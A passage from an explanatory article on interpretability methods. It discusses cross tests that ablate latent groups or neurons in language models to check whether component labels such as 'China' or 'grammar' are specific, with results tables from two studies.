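The model still named a capital without the China group, and still produced words related to China without the capital-city group. General damage would be unlikely to cause such orderly mistakes. But Deng and colleagues chose the groups for countries and their facts partly by knocking out several candidates and keeping those whose removal gave the most orderly changes, so these examples are not an independent test.

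Their steering experiments are more convincing because they used differently worded questions. When the researchers removed one country's group and amplified another's, the model answered about the second country 96% of the time. The same procedure worked 75% of the time for words to translate and 48% of the time for verbs the model had to put into another form, such as the past tense.

They also ran a cross test. Accuracy was 100% on every task before the removals, and the table gives accuracy afterwards. Where the removed groups came from the task being tested, the figure covers only questions about other concepts and relations.

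| Groups removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| From word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| From verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The groups for countries and their capitals, currencies and languages were highly specific. Removing the China group, for example, generally left the model able to answer questions about Nigeria. Removing the verb groups lowered accuracy on country facts by 27 points, so a label such as "past tense" can't fully describe what they do. The experiment had no random groups of equal size, so it doesn't show whether removing the verb groups is unusually harmful or whether removing that many active latents always does this much damage.

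### Shared causes and labels that are too narrow

A component that fails the cross test can still be important. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that models learn general operations and reuse them in many tasks, which might help them cope with new ones. The prediction does depend on the shared component, and the knockout correctly detects this, but the component doesn't belong to one task. Deleting a shared MLP block to remove one ability would therefore damage others as well.

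Sometimes a component's label is right but too narrow. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger cross test on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks fell into four domains taken from research on the human brain. For each task, they used attribution patching to select the top 0.1% of MLP neurons, replaced their activations with values from a prompt with a different correct answer, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

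| Neurons selected on a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Over all pairs of tasks, the average loss was 25.9% within a domain and 2.5% across domains. The within-domain average mostly reflects formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

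Suppose a researcher selected neurons using a subject–verb agreement task and labelled them accordingly. The neurons would look perfectly specific when tested against arithmetic, but probably not when tested against another grammar task, since knocking out language neurons does on average a fifth of the maximum possible harm to other language tasks. A label such as "grammar" would fit both results better. The precision of the label that a cross test can support therefore depends on the comparison tasks, and a good test includes closely related tasks as well as distant ones. For the "city names" neuron, that means prompts about rivers and people as well as sums.

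A researcher who widens a label after seeing these results has fitted it to the data, so the new label needs new tests. If the label "grammar" is right, knocking out the component should lower performance on a grammar task that wasn't used to choose the label, and should cause little or no loss on a new arithmetic task.
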